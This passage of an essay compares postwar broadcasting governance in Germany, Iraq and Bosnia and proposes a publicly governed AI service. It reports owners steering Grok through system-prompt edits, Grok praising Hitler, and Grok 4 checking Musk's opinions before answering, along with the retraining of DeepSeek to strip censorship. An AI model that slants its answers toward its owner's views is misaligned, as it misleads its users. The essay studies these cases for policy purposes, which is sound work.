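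### The open campaign

Clay made the campaign public at a press conference on 28 October 1947, after his instructions to his staff had leaked. He spoke only of defending "the principles in which we believe" and attacking others. The journalists called it an anti-communist campaign, and he did not correct them. The campaign changed the political purpose of the whole zone's media. Clay had just been in Washington but apparently had not asked for approval, and his government learned of the change at roughly the same time as the reporters.

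Radio carried much of the campaign because Germans had plenty of receivers and newsprint was scarce. In November the military government began a series of talks called "Freedom vs. Totalitarianism". *The American Forces Network in the Cold War* reports that it also required every German-language station in the zone to carry a Voice of America programme each evening, a practice that lasted well into the 1950s.

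The most useful station was RIAS (Radio in the American Sector), in Berlin. Its signal covered nearly all of the Soviet zone, and the Americans extended the Frankfurt and Munich transmissions to the rest. Like *Die Neue Zeitung*, RIAS was openly American, and the ICD never planned to give it to Germans.

The other stations presented themselves as German. A February 1948 directive promised that their German programmes would remain factual and independent, and that the German media would be free to treat communism as they saw fit. Hartenian finds that the stations' practice contradicted this directive. The ICD could still censor their broadcasts.

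The licensed newspapers were harder to enlist. According to the ICD's summary of their reaction, dated 7 November 1947, editors complained that Germany had no part in the quarrel and that the campaign resembled the drives Goebbels's ministry had ordered before Germany attacked its neighbours. They also thought it unfair for the Americans' publications to get more paper if theirs did not. Later, most of the press opposed German rearmament, which the United States came to support. Carlebach's removal in August 1947 had shown that the newspapers were not safe from pressure, but they could criticise the campaign in print, while the radio stations had to broadcast it.

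In February 1948 Eberhard Taubert, who had worked on anti-communist propaganda in Goebbels's ministry, offered proposals for the campaign. The Americans' new aim was close enough to his old one that he could suggest ways to serve it. Friedrich Minssen sent three of Taubert's plans to the American diplomat Robert Murphy, including one for a secret anti-communist information agency, and Taubert wrote to Murphy himself eleven days later.

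### Why neither the state nor business got the stations

While OMGUS was using the stations for its own campaign, it was also deciding how to keep German politicians from doing the same. *What Makes “Free” Radio?* (Tröger 2013) reconstructs the argument from the military government's files.

The case against state ownership came from German history. The post office had gained a majority stake in the national radio company in 1926, and with it control of nine regional stations. The ICD believed this centralisation explained how the Nazis had built their propaganda system so quickly. After the war the post office wanted its old position back, and German politicians generally preferred a state enterprise under a new national agency. OMGUS rejected several of their draft laws.

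Some Americans favoured commercial radio, which they had at home. J. H. Hills, who directed information control in Württemberg-Baden, argued that German radio would never be politically independent while any government agency owned part of it. But there were too few frequencies for stations to compete, and German businesses were too poor to support them. Listeners were already paying a fee on each receiver, and officials concluded that a station funded with public money could not be privately owned. German legislators also strongly opposed private radio.

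These obstacles were mostly temporary, and OMGUS treated them that way. Clay hoped eventually to see 20 or 30 private stations, and as late as December 1948 the head of the radio branch wrote that policy favoured commercial broadcasting. West Germany's public-service system was therefore partly the result of shortages. But OMGUS had also decided in 1947 that no single governmental, economic or religious interest should dominate a station, and this principle outlasted the shortages.

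Tröger favors a different explanation, that public bodies were easier to use for Cold War propaganda. This better explains why the Americans were slow to give up control of the stations than why they chose public bodies to run them. A council of churches, unions and universities is hard for an outside power to use, because that power must persuade many members and no member alone can give the newsroom orders.

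### Boards and licence fees

Each station became a public-service broadcaster under the law of its state. A council drawn from groups such as unions, churches and universities supervised it, and its main income was the receiver fee. OMGUS wanted the stations to fund themselves so that no government could control them through its budget. They could also sell advertising, but OMGUS kept the right to object to it because sponsors might want to influence the programmes.

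OMGUS at first expected the post office to keep running the transmitters. The Federal Constitutional Court's *First Television Case* (1961) recounts that the occupiers eventually transferred the broadcasting property of the post office and the old national company to the new stations. After that, a ministry could no longer pressure an editor by threatening to switch off a transmitter.

The Americans handed the radio stations over to Germans during 1949. A newspaper report, Press' *Germans to Control Munich Radio* (1949), dates the transfer of Radio Munich to 25 January, with Frankfurt to follow soon. The Gisborne Herald's *Bremen Radio Handed Over to Germans* (1949) reports a ceremony in Bremen on 5 April, at which the new manager promised to keep the station free of "authorities and interest groups". Tröger instead writes that Stuttgart was first, on 22 July, and that Bremen remained American.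 The newspapers are better evidence because they reported the events as they happened, so Stuttgart was probably among the last.

Clay told Stuttgart's listeners that they had to be "advising stockholders" of their station or they would lose it. But the new laws gave listeners no vote. They influenced the station through the organisations on the council, and people who belonged to none of these had to hope someone else would speak for them.

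### Adenauer's television company

Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, made the first serious attempt by a German government to take back broadcasting. He wanted a second television channel, but the states, which were responsible for broadcasting, would not agree to his terms. On 25 July 1960 he founded a company to run it. The federal government put up 12,000 of the 23,000 marks of capital, and a minister, Fritz Schäffer, held the rest on behalf of the states. No state wanted to join, so a month later Schäffer transferred his shares to the federal government, which then owned the whole company.

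The company had some safeguards on paper. Its charter contained programming principles and provided for a supervisory council of up to 15 members. Two churches, the Central Council of Jews, the employers and the unions would each nominate one member, and the government could nominate the other ten.

Hamburg and Hesse took the government to the Federal Constitutional Court. According to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, an interim order of 17 December 1960 had already doomed the channel. On 28 February 1961 the court ruled that Article 5 of the Basic Law, which protects freedom of broadcasting, forbids leaving broadcasting at the mercy of the state or any one social group. All relevant groups had to be able to influence a broadcaster's supervisory bodies and have a say in its programmes.

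The Court did not need to find that the government had interfered in a programme, because the shareholder could change the charter or dissolve the company whenever it liked, even if the council and director were independent for now. The judges called the difference between safeguards in a law and safeguards in a company's articles "elementary". The same objection applies to AI companies' model charters.

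The Court allowed private companies to broadcast if the law ensured that their organisation gave the relevant groups a comparable say. This leaves room for a private AI company with a mixed supervisory board, at least in Germany, where the constitution obliges legislators to protect diversity in broadcasting. In the United States, a law imposing such a board on a private company would probably violate the First Amendment.

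In 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court relied on the small number of possible broadcasters. Its *Third Broadcasting Case* (1981) held that private broadcasting would need legal safeguards even if frequencies were no longer scarce. A later judgment required legislators to prevent anyone from gaining predominant power over opinion, and the *North Rhine-Westphalia Broadcasting Case* (1991) extended the guarantee for public broadcasting to new services using new technology. None of these rulings concerned chatbots, but their reasoning depends more on influence over opinion than on radio frequencies, so a German legislator could build on it to regulate AI information systems.

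### How many politicians a board can hold

The states founded ZDF, a national channel, after Adenauer's company failed. In 2009 its director wanted to reappoint the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, but needed the administrative council's agreement. openDemocracy's *Public service broadcasters under pressure* reports that Hesse's prime minister and his political allies blocked the reappointment. Members of the Green party tried to take the matter to the Constitutional Court but could not get the required support of a quarter of the federal parliament, according to Dörr's *The Federal Constitutional Court’s ZDF Ruling and its Consequences* (2016). The governments of Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg then brought their own cases.

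The Court looked at who sat on ZDF's bodies. The larger of them, the television council, set guidelines for programmes and elected the director.

| Members of the television council before the ruling | Seats | Close to the state? |
|---|---|---|
| State governments | 16 | Yes |
| Federal government | 3 | Yes |
| Political parties | 12 | Yes |
| Local authorities | 3 | Yes |
| Religious communities | 5 | No |
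| Other named associations, such as unions and employers | 22 | No |
| Other areas of society, chosen directly by the state prime ministers | 16 | Officially no |

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014) classified the first four groups, 34 of the 77 members (about 44 percent), as part of the state or close to it. It limited such members to one-third of full councils and their committees, so that there would be at least two independent members for each one close to the state. It also ruled that prime ministers could not freely choose the 16 members of the last group. With those seats included, governments and parties filled 65 percent of the total.

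The limit matters most when a decision needs more than a simple majority. Electing the director took three-fifths of the members, or 47 of 77 votes, so any 31 members could block a candidate, and the 34 members close to the state could do it alone. The council now has 60 members, according to Observacom's *Public Media in Germany*. At most 20 of them can be close to the state, and those 20 would need the support of five independent members to block an election.

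People count as "close to the state" if they have political power or compete for an office that brings it. Party delegates and mayors therefore count, while judges and university representatives do not, even though the state pays many of them. Senior politicians count toward the limit even if a union or charity nominates them. Council members must be free from instructions and can be removed only for an important reason, and the public must be able to learn what the councils discuss and decide.

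One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought the limit too weak. He wanted no members of governments on the administrative council and at most a few on the television council. His best evidence was the "circles of friends", two informal groups, divided along party lines, that agreed on decisions before the official meetings. All but one of the television council's members belonged to one of these groups. A union delegate who joined neither would lose all influence, so the parties could shape the votes of members who had no formal connection to them. The majority of the judges knew about the circles and hoped that reducing the number of politicians would weaken them.

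The states signed a new treaty in June 2015 (Moritz, 2015), and Dörr judged that it largely met the Court's requirements. Churches and the Jewish community had five seats, and in the statement *ZDF State Treaty must reflect ideological plurality*, Germany's humanists demanded equal treatment for people without a religion. The Court had admitted that no list of associations could reproduce society, and it required legislators to keep the list from becoming fixed.

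### The German system today

Funding for German public broadcasting is still better protected than most. In December 2020 Saxony-Anhalt refused to approve an increase in the household fee that an independent commission had recommended. The following summer the Constitutional Court imposed the increase, raising the fee to 18.36 euros a month. In the United States, by contrast, Congress in July 2025 cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. The corporation's board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

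Independent boards have not always supervised well. In 2022 the director of rbb, the broadcaster for Berlin and Brandenburg, lost her job after journalists, not the board, exposed a scandal over expenses and contracts. The two states agreed on a stricter treaty in 2023, and rbb complained that it violated broadcasting freedom. The Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint in 2025, as osna.fm's *RBB's Challenge to Broadcasting Treaty Fails in Court* reports. One disputed rule set a minimum amount of regional programming. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the required programming took up little airtime and left journalists free to decide the content. A legislature may therefore require a broadcaster to cover a subject, but not dictate what it says.

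Many conservatives complain that the public broadcasters lean left. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the duty to pay the fee would become unconstitutional if the broadcasters' programmes as a whole grossly lacked diversity and balance for at least two years. A viewer will find that very hard to prove, but the ruling at least lets courts consider the quality of the output as well as the make-up of the boards.

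### Governments and owners that steer AI

China controls its chatbots most directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A 2024 technical standard set numerical tests for these rules. A company must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these.

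The second requirement is cleverer than the first because users notice a refusal and may look elsewhere, while a politically acceptable answer about Chinese history gives them less reason to. But people outside China can retrain open-weight models to remove some of the censorship. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics.

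The United States has used its power as a customer through an executive order of July 2025, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order defines neutral models as nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and it names no right-wing dogma. A company that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting its system down.

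The White House budget office issued the detailed rules in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must ask companies for documents such as the model's technical description and acceptable-use policy, and for a way staff can report biased answers. In some cases they can also ask how the company instructs its model. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, published a draft contract clause on the same principles.

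The order is much milder than China's rules, because a company can decline federal business and keep operating. Its disclosure requirements would be useful under any government. But companies prefer to train one model for all their customers, so a condition in a government contract can indirectly affect what the public reads, without any law about public speech. A future president could keep the procedure but replace DEI with another example, so that companies look for a different bias.

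At xAI, the owner steered the chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for making the change without approval. After the South African episode in May, which xAI also attributed to an unauthorised change, the company began publishing Grok's system prompts.

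In July xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. The company removed the line and later blamed old instructions that an update had accidentally restored for 16 hours. Because the prompts were now public, outsiders could see the line appear and disappear, which made the cause easier to find but did not prevent the damage.

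The same week, according to the *New York Times*, Grok answered that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. An AI company's owner can change every user's answer overnight, whereas Clay had to work through an agency, reserved hours and reluctant editors, and still met open criticism in the licensed press.

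A duty to publish a model's instructions would deal with some of this. Clay's headquarters avoided giving newspapers written guidance because it feared Germans would keep the documents, and a public record of every instruction would give companies and governments the same reason to hesitate. Publication would not reveal steering through training, however. Users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects, although its published instructions did not include this.

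### A publicly owned model

Germany's alternative to political and commercial media owners was the public institution, and a few public institutions now have their own AI models. The most complete example is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages and published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

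This openness goes further than anything in German broadcasting. A researcher who suspects a slant can look for its origin in the training text, which is impossible with the leading commercial models. The model's owner also could not secretly change a copy that someone had downloaded. Although Apertus is open, a company that offers it to the public can still add hidden instructions.

Apertus also has no equivalent of a broadcasting council. The universities and their researchers decide how to train it. Universities do not count as close to the state under the German test, but a few dozen scientists are a narrow group to decide what counts as a fair answer about immigration. They wrote a charter of Swiss values for the model, including neutrality and consensus. This is a reasonable start for Switzerland, but such a charter would be harder to write for a country with less consensus.

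A public AI service could combine Apertus's openness with ZDF's structure. A law would create a council of, say, 30 members, no more than 10 of them close to the state. The council would appoint the director by a three-fifths majority and approve the rules for political subjects. The director would handle everything else. Every change to the model's instructions would go into a public record, and an independent commission would set several years' funding in advance. Since the council could not read every answer, it would also need to test the model and sample its answers at random, as an outside inspector would at a private company.

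### Cost, audience, speed and the parties

Training a model like Apertus is affordable. The larger version took roughly 6 million hours of advanced AI chip time. At an assumed 3 euros an hour, that costs 18 million euros, about 0.2 percent of the nearly 9 billion euros that German households pay for public broadcasting each year. Failed experiments and salaries would add to the cost.

Serving the public could cost more. If 10 million people each asked 20 questions a week, the service would answer 10.4 billion questions a year, which at 0.2 cents an answer would cost about 21 million euros. If it also searched the web and reasoned at length, at ten times the price, the bill would be 208 million, or a little over 2 percent of the fee. A rich country could afford that, but it would struggle to keep up with the leading companies, which spend billions on each generation of models. Falling prices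 would let a public service stay a year or so behind them, which is probably good enough for explaining a ballot measure but not for writing software.

The more serious problem with that gap is that people may not use a second-best chatbot. When Apertus was released, it was roughly as good as open models from the year before, and it was not witty enough to attract users. Most people want one assistant for everything, and politics makes up a small share of what they ask. A public service that answered only civic questions would mainly attract people who already follow the news.

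American radio in Germany suggests a way to avoid this. The American Forces Network broadcast in English to the occupation troops, but Germans listened too, and in 1954 they sent it more than 58,000 letters. *The American Forces Network in the Cold War* reports that the network's 1955 schedule was 53 percent music and 19 percent news and information. Germans tuned in for the music, and many trusted the news because the station did not seem to be trying to persuade them. That trust was somewhat misplaced, since the army's editorial policy admitted only commentators who supported American policy or criticised it in a "constructive, non-communist manner". The Federal Constitutional Court also requires public broadcasters to offer entertainment, not merely to fill the gaps that private stations leave. A public AI model would need to help with everyday tasks such as homework and recipes before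 many people asked it about elections.

Even then, the public model might reach most of its users through other products. Public broadcasters, libraries and schools could build it into services that people already visit. It could also serve as a benchmark for commercial chatbots. If they regularly left out a fact that the public model gave voters, journalists could report the omission and ask the companies to explain it.

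Councils are slow, but most of the delay need not affect daily work. ZDF's council sets general guidelines and leaves programmes to the director, and an AI council could do the same. It would need an emergency rule for a model that began to praise Hitler, under which the director would restore the previous version at once and explain the decision to the council afterwards. Correcting the council itself takes longer. More than six years passed between the Brender affair and the start of ZDF's new council in 2016, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time. The case against Adenauer took seven months because the judges had a single act to consider and could stop the channel with an interim order. Courts should also be able to issue an interim order suspending a disputed appointment to an AI council.

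The objection with the most evidence is that parties would capture the council. The one-third limit stops politicians from outvoting everyone else, but the circles of friends Paulus described worked through the other two-thirds. An AI council could exclude ministers altogether, as he proposed, publish each member's votes, and fill some seats by drawing lots among adult residents, who would owe their place to no party or association. People chosen by lot would know less about AI than a union's media expert, and the parties would court them. But they would serve only one term, so the parties would have to win over new members every few years.

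In both 1961 and 2014, state governments brought the lawsuits that defeated the politicians. They had the right to sue, the money to do it and a political reason to try. A country without strong states would have to give that right to somebody else, such as opposition parties, an ombudsman or a fixed number of citizens. In 2009 the Greens could not get the quarter of the federal parliament they needed to sue, so the law should set the threshold low enough for a determined minority to reach.

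## Working where rival sources cannot be shut off: Iraq and Bosnia

Germans in the American zone could listen to British and Soviet radio, but the ICD decided who could print a newspaper there and who could use the transmitters. An AI reformer would have no such control, because people would still have foreign chatbots, social networks and open-weight models. It therefore matters how much the American success in Germany depended on keeping most rivals out. The United States and its allies could not keep rivals out when they later tried to rebuild the media in Bosnia after 1995 and Iraq after 2003. Iraq was also violent and badly run, so by itself it proves little about the effect of competition. Bosnia was much safer, so comparing the two helps to separate the causes.

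### The Pentagon's plan for Iraq

On 16 January 2003, two months before the invasion, two Pentagon offices proposed a "Rapid Reaction Media Team". *Iraq* (Battle, 2007) includes their paper and a timeline of what followed. Under the proposal, hand-picked Iraqis would be "the face" of the operation, working alongside American and British experts, and a temporary media commissioner would act against "hate media". Within 12 months, the United States would have a system in place to serve "as a model for free media in the Arab world".

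*American Strategic Communication in Iraq* (Pamment, 2012) describes the planned network as a 24-hour satellite news channel, two ordinary television channels, two radio stations and a national newspaper. It was supposed to be as balanced as the BBC, but its $100 million came from the military budget, and the Pentagon office in charge of psychological warfare helped oversee it. *Die Neue Zeitung* had the same conflict between reporting the news and speaking for a government.

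The planners compared Iraqis to North Koreans who switch off state television at night and find South Korean programmes in the morning. They did not allow for the other programmes Iraqis would find. *Message Control* (Government Executive, 2004) reports that the US military lifted the Saddam Hussein government's ban on satellite dishes after the invasion. A dish cost about $200 and received more than 300 channels from the region, according to *Mediated Hegemony* (Isakhan, 2008). Iran had started an Arabic news channel, al-Alam, before the war. The channel hired Iraqi presenters, and Iraqis could watch it without a dish.

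SHAEF's planners closed the German media to make room for their own, whereas in Iraq the state media collapsed and others replaced them. Isakhan counts about 100 new publications by the end of May 2003 and about 200 newspapers across the country by the middle of the year. Some printed wild rumours, including a story that American soldiers wore sunglasses that let them see through women's clothes.

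Pamment criticises the planners for concentrating on what to broadcast and giving hardly any thought to how Iraqis would receive it. They also set aims that nobody could measure, such as giving Iraqis hope. Their plan for a new weekly newspaper with separate sections for Shia, Sunni and Kurdish readers contradicted their aim of stopping Iraq from splitting into three.

### The Iraqi Media Network in 2003

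On 11 March 2003 the Pentagon gave a $15 million contract to Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defence contractor, without inviting other bids. SAIC had worked with American special forces but had no experience in media. On 10 April, the day after Baghdad fell, SAIC's television director, the exiled journalist Ahmed al-Rikaby, announced "Welcome to the new Iraq" from a tent that American soldiers had put up. The Iraqi Media Network began television broadcasts from Baghdad on 13 May, and its newspaper, *as-Sabah*, had a first print run of 50,000 copies.

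The occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) under Paul Bremer, abolished the information ministry and gave its equipment to the network. According to Battle, the network kept a few hundred of the ministry's staff, and more than 5,000 lost their jobs. Isakhan puts the number who lost their regular income at 7,000. Many of them knew how to produce a newspaper or a broadcast, and Pamment thinks they fuelled the growth of independent publishing. The ICD could, at least in theory, bar a German journalist from the whole trade in its zone, but the CPA could only bar people from its own network, which supplied its competitors with trained staff.

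The people who stayed received no pay in June and went on strike. They struck again when they learned they would get the old ministry's salary of $120 a month. American managers on the project earned more than $200 an hour.

Don North, a former NBC correspondent who advised the network, later told Democratic senators that it had no money for camera batteries or tripods, and that managers refused $500 for a dish to receive the Reuters news feed. He said the CPA ordered the staff to cover its daily news conferences, which left them little time to report from the street. Meanwhile, SAIC's contract had grown to $82.3 million by the end of September, and materials accounted for about 71 percent of the costs. The Pentagon's inspector general found that SAIC's first programme manager had bought a Hummer and a pickup truck for personal use and chartered a cargo jet to fly them to Iraq.

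Al-Rikaby resigned on 5 August, saying that the network had too little money to compete with al-Jazeera, the Qatar-based satellite news channel, and that low pay had driven staff away. Former colleagues told the *Daily Telegraph* that the real trouble was incompetence and nepotism, and he called this a smear campaign. North's account supports him about the equipment. But the contract was large enough that the main problem was how the Pentagon and SAIC spent the money.

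Exiles held important jobs in the network, as they had at *Die Neue Zeitung*. The network's chief editor, George Mansour, had lived in Canada. He insisted that his journalists were genuine Iraqis, but some viewers mocked their American and British accents. But exile was not always a handicap. Saad al-Bazzaz had published the newspaper *Azzaman* in London before he brought it to Baghdad, and Isakhan calls it enormously popular and professional, despite allegations that Saudi Arabia paid for it. Bazzaz ran his own newspaper, whereas al-Rikaby and Mansour worked for the occupiers. The exiles at *Die Neue Zeitung* had also worked for the occupiers, but their readers had little else to read.

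### Who watched the network

Pamment writes that within six months, polls suggested as few as one in ten Iraqis watched the network. In another poll, which the *Village Voice* reported in November 2003, 67 percent of Iraqis with satellite receivers preferred television news from al-Jazeera or its Saudi-owned rival al-Arabiya. Miller (2004) wrote that people who could receive the two channels were more likely to trust them than the American network.

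Dish owners were probably richer than other Iraqis, and some may have bought a dish because they disliked the network. The 67 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about the whole population, but it does show what happened when people had a choice. In Germany, about half the readers in a survey preferred *Die Neue Zeitung* to any of the licensed newspapers, but the Americans had approved every newspaper being compared.

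By January 2006 nearly half of Iraqis watched the network's television channel, al-Iraqiya, according to a report in Battle's timeline. The CPA had handed most of its media to an interim Iraqi government in June 2004, and Isakhan writes that the outlets became more credible and popular once American control ended. Other changes may have helped, including a new contractor and satellite distribution from January 2004. But al-Iraqiya gained this audience while al-Jazeera and the other rivals were still broadcasting, so competition alone cannot explain why so few people watched in 2003.

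The larger audience did not make al-Iraqiya independent. Critics complained that it had become a propaganda tool for the leading Shia politicians. The CPA announced a public-broadcasting framework for it in May 2004, only weeks before handing over power. In Germany, OMGUS spent years arguing with state legislatures over the broadcasting laws before it gave up the stations.

### Goldstein's comparison with Germany

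The political scientist Cora Sol Goldstein has made the most direct comparison between the two occupations. Small Wars Journal's *Military Review* (2008) summarises her argument that American press policy in Iraq "failed miserably" and that its makers might have found a better plan in occupied Germany. In the US Army's journal Military Review (2010), she called the German occupation an "implausible model" for Iraq because the countries were so different.

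The Second World War had killed about 7 percent of Germans and left most German cities in rubble, and the American occupiers faced no armed resistance. The invasion of Iraq killed fewer than 6,000 Iraqi soldiers, and insurgents got hold of weapons that the coalition had failed to secure. Germans still saw themselves as one nation, while the fall of Saddam Hussein set off violence among Shia, Sunnis and Kurds. Germans also feared the Soviet Union, which made the Americans look like the better alternative. The last two differences matter most for the media, because a German editor could write for one national public and the obvious rivals to the American-backed press were newspapers and stations under Soviet control.

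Goldstein's two articles are compatible if the lesson from Germany was to understand local politics and change course when necessary. She credits OMGUS with dropping its most punitive policies once it saw that they alienated Germans. The CPA purged members of Saddam's Baath Party and dissolved the army within weeks of Bremer's arrival, and did not begin to reverse the purge until April 2004.

Her own proposal is less convincing. She thinks the Americans should have partitioned Iraq, concentrated on the Sunni and Kurdish centre and north, and left the Shia south to its religious parties. That would have given each broadcaster a more uniform audience, but drawing the border, especially through Baghdad, could easily have started the fighting it was meant to prevent.

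### Other explanations for the failure

Violence explains much of what happened later. In April 2004 the new contractor's project director could travel only a mile or so from the Green Zone, the fortified American district of Baghdad. By April 2007 at least 27 people working for the network had died, three of them killed by American forces. But the strikes, resignations and poor audience figures all came in 2003, before the worst of the fighting, and the insurgency does not explain why the staff went unpaid.

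Poor planning better explains that first year. Kadhum (2012), in *The Media in Transition*, describes competing plans from the State Department, the Pentagon and the congressionally funded United States Institute of Peace. The Pentagon's plan won, and its contractor knew more about controlling information than about running a newsroom. Salisbury (2024), in *Too Soft*, found something similar in the purge of the Baath Party. The State Department and the CIA had studied Germany and advised removing only the top ranks and indicted war criminals, but the Pentagon thought their experts too lenient and ignored them.

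*The Pathology of Media Intervention in Iraq 2003-2008* (2009) mainly blames contracting. It argues that the project was doomed from the start because nobody properly supervised the contractors and because the Bush administration left out independent-minded Iraqi and Arab journalists, who had long experience of dealing with hostile governments.

The occupiers were also slow. According to Middle East Quarterly, the US military usually took three to five days to approve even a leaflet, and by then insurgents had given their own version of events. In Germany in 1945, a late American leaflet would have had fewer competing accounts.

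Finally, many Iraqis did not accept the Americans' right to regulate their press. In June 2003 Bremer's Order 14 banned material that incited violence or called for the return of the Baath Party, with penalties of up to a year in prison. It gave Bremer himself the power to close newspapers. The editor of a satirical magazine said the order sounded "like the same old thing". An independent media commission followed only in March 2004.

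That same month Bremer closed *al-Hawza*, a small weekly belonging to the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, for 60 days. The closure made the newspaper famous. Thousands of people protested, and within about a week Sadr's militia was fighting coalition troops, though the arrest of one of Sadr's aides also contributed. Emil Carlebach had no militia to support him when the Americans removed him from the *Frankfurter Rundschau* in 1947.

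In November 2005 the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that the American military, through a contractor called the Lincoln Group, was secretly paying Iraqi newspapers to print articles written by American troops. An internal investigation concluded that the payments could damage American credibility and should stop. The network had already suffered because people regarded it as American propaganda, and the scandal gave Iraqis a reason to suspect even newspapers that had not taken part.

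### Transmitters, licences and a new channel in Bosnia

The Dayton peace agreement of 1995 ended the war among Bosnia's Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and divided the country into a Serb republic and a Bosniak-Croat federation. NATO sent about 60,000 troops, roughly one for every 60 inhabitants, compared with about one American soldier for every 170 people in Iraq in 2003. Bosnia therefore had far more security, and after Dayton there was very little fighting.

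Each community in Bosnia still had its own television, and many people could also watch state television from Serbia or Croatia. Western governments paid for the Open Broadcast Network, which linked several local stations into a channel meant for everyone. It went on air on 7 September 1996, a week before the first post-war elections, too late to have much effect on them. The authorities in Sarajevo had obstructed it, and much of the country could not receive its signal.

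Donors spent about $20 million on the network over roughly five years. Most of its viewers were in Bosniak areas, and it never became the main source of news for all three communities. It survived as a commercial channel after the donors stopped paying.

NATO used force against Bosnian Serb television, whose main studio was in Pale, near Sarajevo. The hardliners who controlled it compared NATO's soldiers with the Nazis. In May 1997 the governments overseeing the peace agreement gave their High Representative, the senior foreign official in Bosnia, the right to suspend media that persistently and blatantly violated it. On 1 October, after the station had distorted a press conference by the chief war crimes prosecutor, NATO troops seized four of its transmitters. The station briefly returned to the air later that month, and the troops took another site.

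The seizure worked partly because NATO gave the transmitters to a studio in Banja Luka instead of broadcasting its own programmes. The studio had broken with Pale and supported Biljana Plavšić, the Serb republic's president. Viewers still got television from Bosnian Serbs, which was easier to accept than a foreign station. But the arrangement made an ally of Plavšić, who later pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity. The Americans in Germany had been stricter about the people they licensed, but they did not have to choose between rival factions that already owned studios.

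In June 1998 the High Representative created the Independent Media Commission to license every broadcaster in Bosnia, which had nearly 300 stations for fewer than four million people. The commission published a code of practice and could warn or fine stations that breached it, or suspend or revoke their licences. Newspapers stayed outside the system and later set up their own press council. In February 2000, with NATO's help, the commission shut down Erotel, which had been relaying Croatian state television without a licence.

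Open incitement became much rarer, although changes of government in Croatia and Serbia in 2000 also helped. In 2001 the commission became part of the Communications Regulatory Agency, which has lasted much longer than the donors' television network did as a shared news source. The agency has had troubles, including years in which politicians failed to appoint a permanent director. Bosnia's new public broadcasting system has fared worse. Its national broadcaster has struggled for years to collect its share of the licence fee, and the country still has no television news that most people in all three communities rely on.

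### How an AI reformer's conditions compare

Bosnia had security, money and foreign specialists, and its new channel still failed to unite the audience. Better protection alone, then, probably would not have given the Iraqi network a national following. The commission did better because it set rules for stations people already watched, so it did not have to persuade anyone to switch.

| Condition | American zone of Germany | Iraq | Bosnia | After a capability shock |
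|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival sources | British and Soviet radio | Hundreds of satellite channels and newspapers | Local stations; Serbian and Croatian television | Foreign chatbots, social networks, open-weight models |
| Audience | One national public | Shia, Sunnis and Kurds | Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks | Political camps, partly sharing the same chatbots |
| Security | No armed resistance | A growing insurgency | Good, under NATO | Probably good, apart from cyberattacks |
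| Competent staff | Scarce | Mostly dismissed | Foreign and local specialists | Mostly at AI companies |
| Local consent | Grew with fear of the Soviets | Weak under American control | Varied by community | Disputed between parties |

A government that set up its own chatbot after a capability shock would face much the same problem as the donors in Bosnia. People would keep using the products they already had, and those who distrusted the government would have the least reason to switch. Rules for the largest existing chatbots would reach more people. As in Bosnia, the regulator could publish a code and start with warnings, though in the United States the code would have to cover disclosure and record-keeping, not political content.

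Divided audiences may be a smaller problem for AI than they were in Bosnia. Serbs and Croats watched different channels, but many Republicans and Democrats use the same few chatbots, so a correction to one chatbot would reach both sides. That advantage will disappear if each party's supporters move to their own product. Regulators should therefore measure trust separately for each party's supporters, since a chatbot's average score can look acceptable even when half the country refuses to use it.

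Security is the part of Iraq's experience least relevant to AI, because a country could go through a capability shock without anyone shooting at journalists. Cyberattacks are a more likely danger and could take a public chatbot offline just when people needed it. Radio and printed notices would still be useful then, provided officials could approve a message in less than three days.

The purge of the Iraqi ministry is a warning against excluding staff too broadly. A government might bar a company's engineers from public work because it distrusted their politics or shareholdings. They would stay in AI anyway, because a competitor would hire them or they could build on an open-weight model, and the government would be short of people who understood the systems. Screening would still make sense for inspectors with access to private records.

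Consent is harder to arrange because a domestic government's opponents might see it as one party trying to control the news, even though it is not a foreign occupier. If it suspended a chatbot popular with those opponents, it could make the product famous, as Bremer did with *al-Hawza*. NATO's handover to Banja Luka suggests that the government should first make sure the same people have another service they are willing to use. Officials cannot pick that service for its politics, since the public would soon find out and trust it less.

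### Which failures better planning could have prevented

The Pentagon could have hired a broadcaster, paid the staff on time and let reporters skip some of Bremer's news conferences. It could have appointed the media commission before the invasion, with Iraqi members and a published code, and brought in the independent journalists it left out. None of this would have required control of the other channels. A better-run network might have had an audience in 2003 similar to al-Iraqiya's in 2006.

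Even so, Iraqis could have compared every American broadcast with al-Jazeera's version the same evening. Dismissed staff could have worked for rivals, and each community could have preferred its own channel. The German licensees faced little of this until licensing ended. An AI reformer should expect all of it from the first day, and should not promise that everyone will use a single service, however fair it is.

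## Ending the controls and measuring the result

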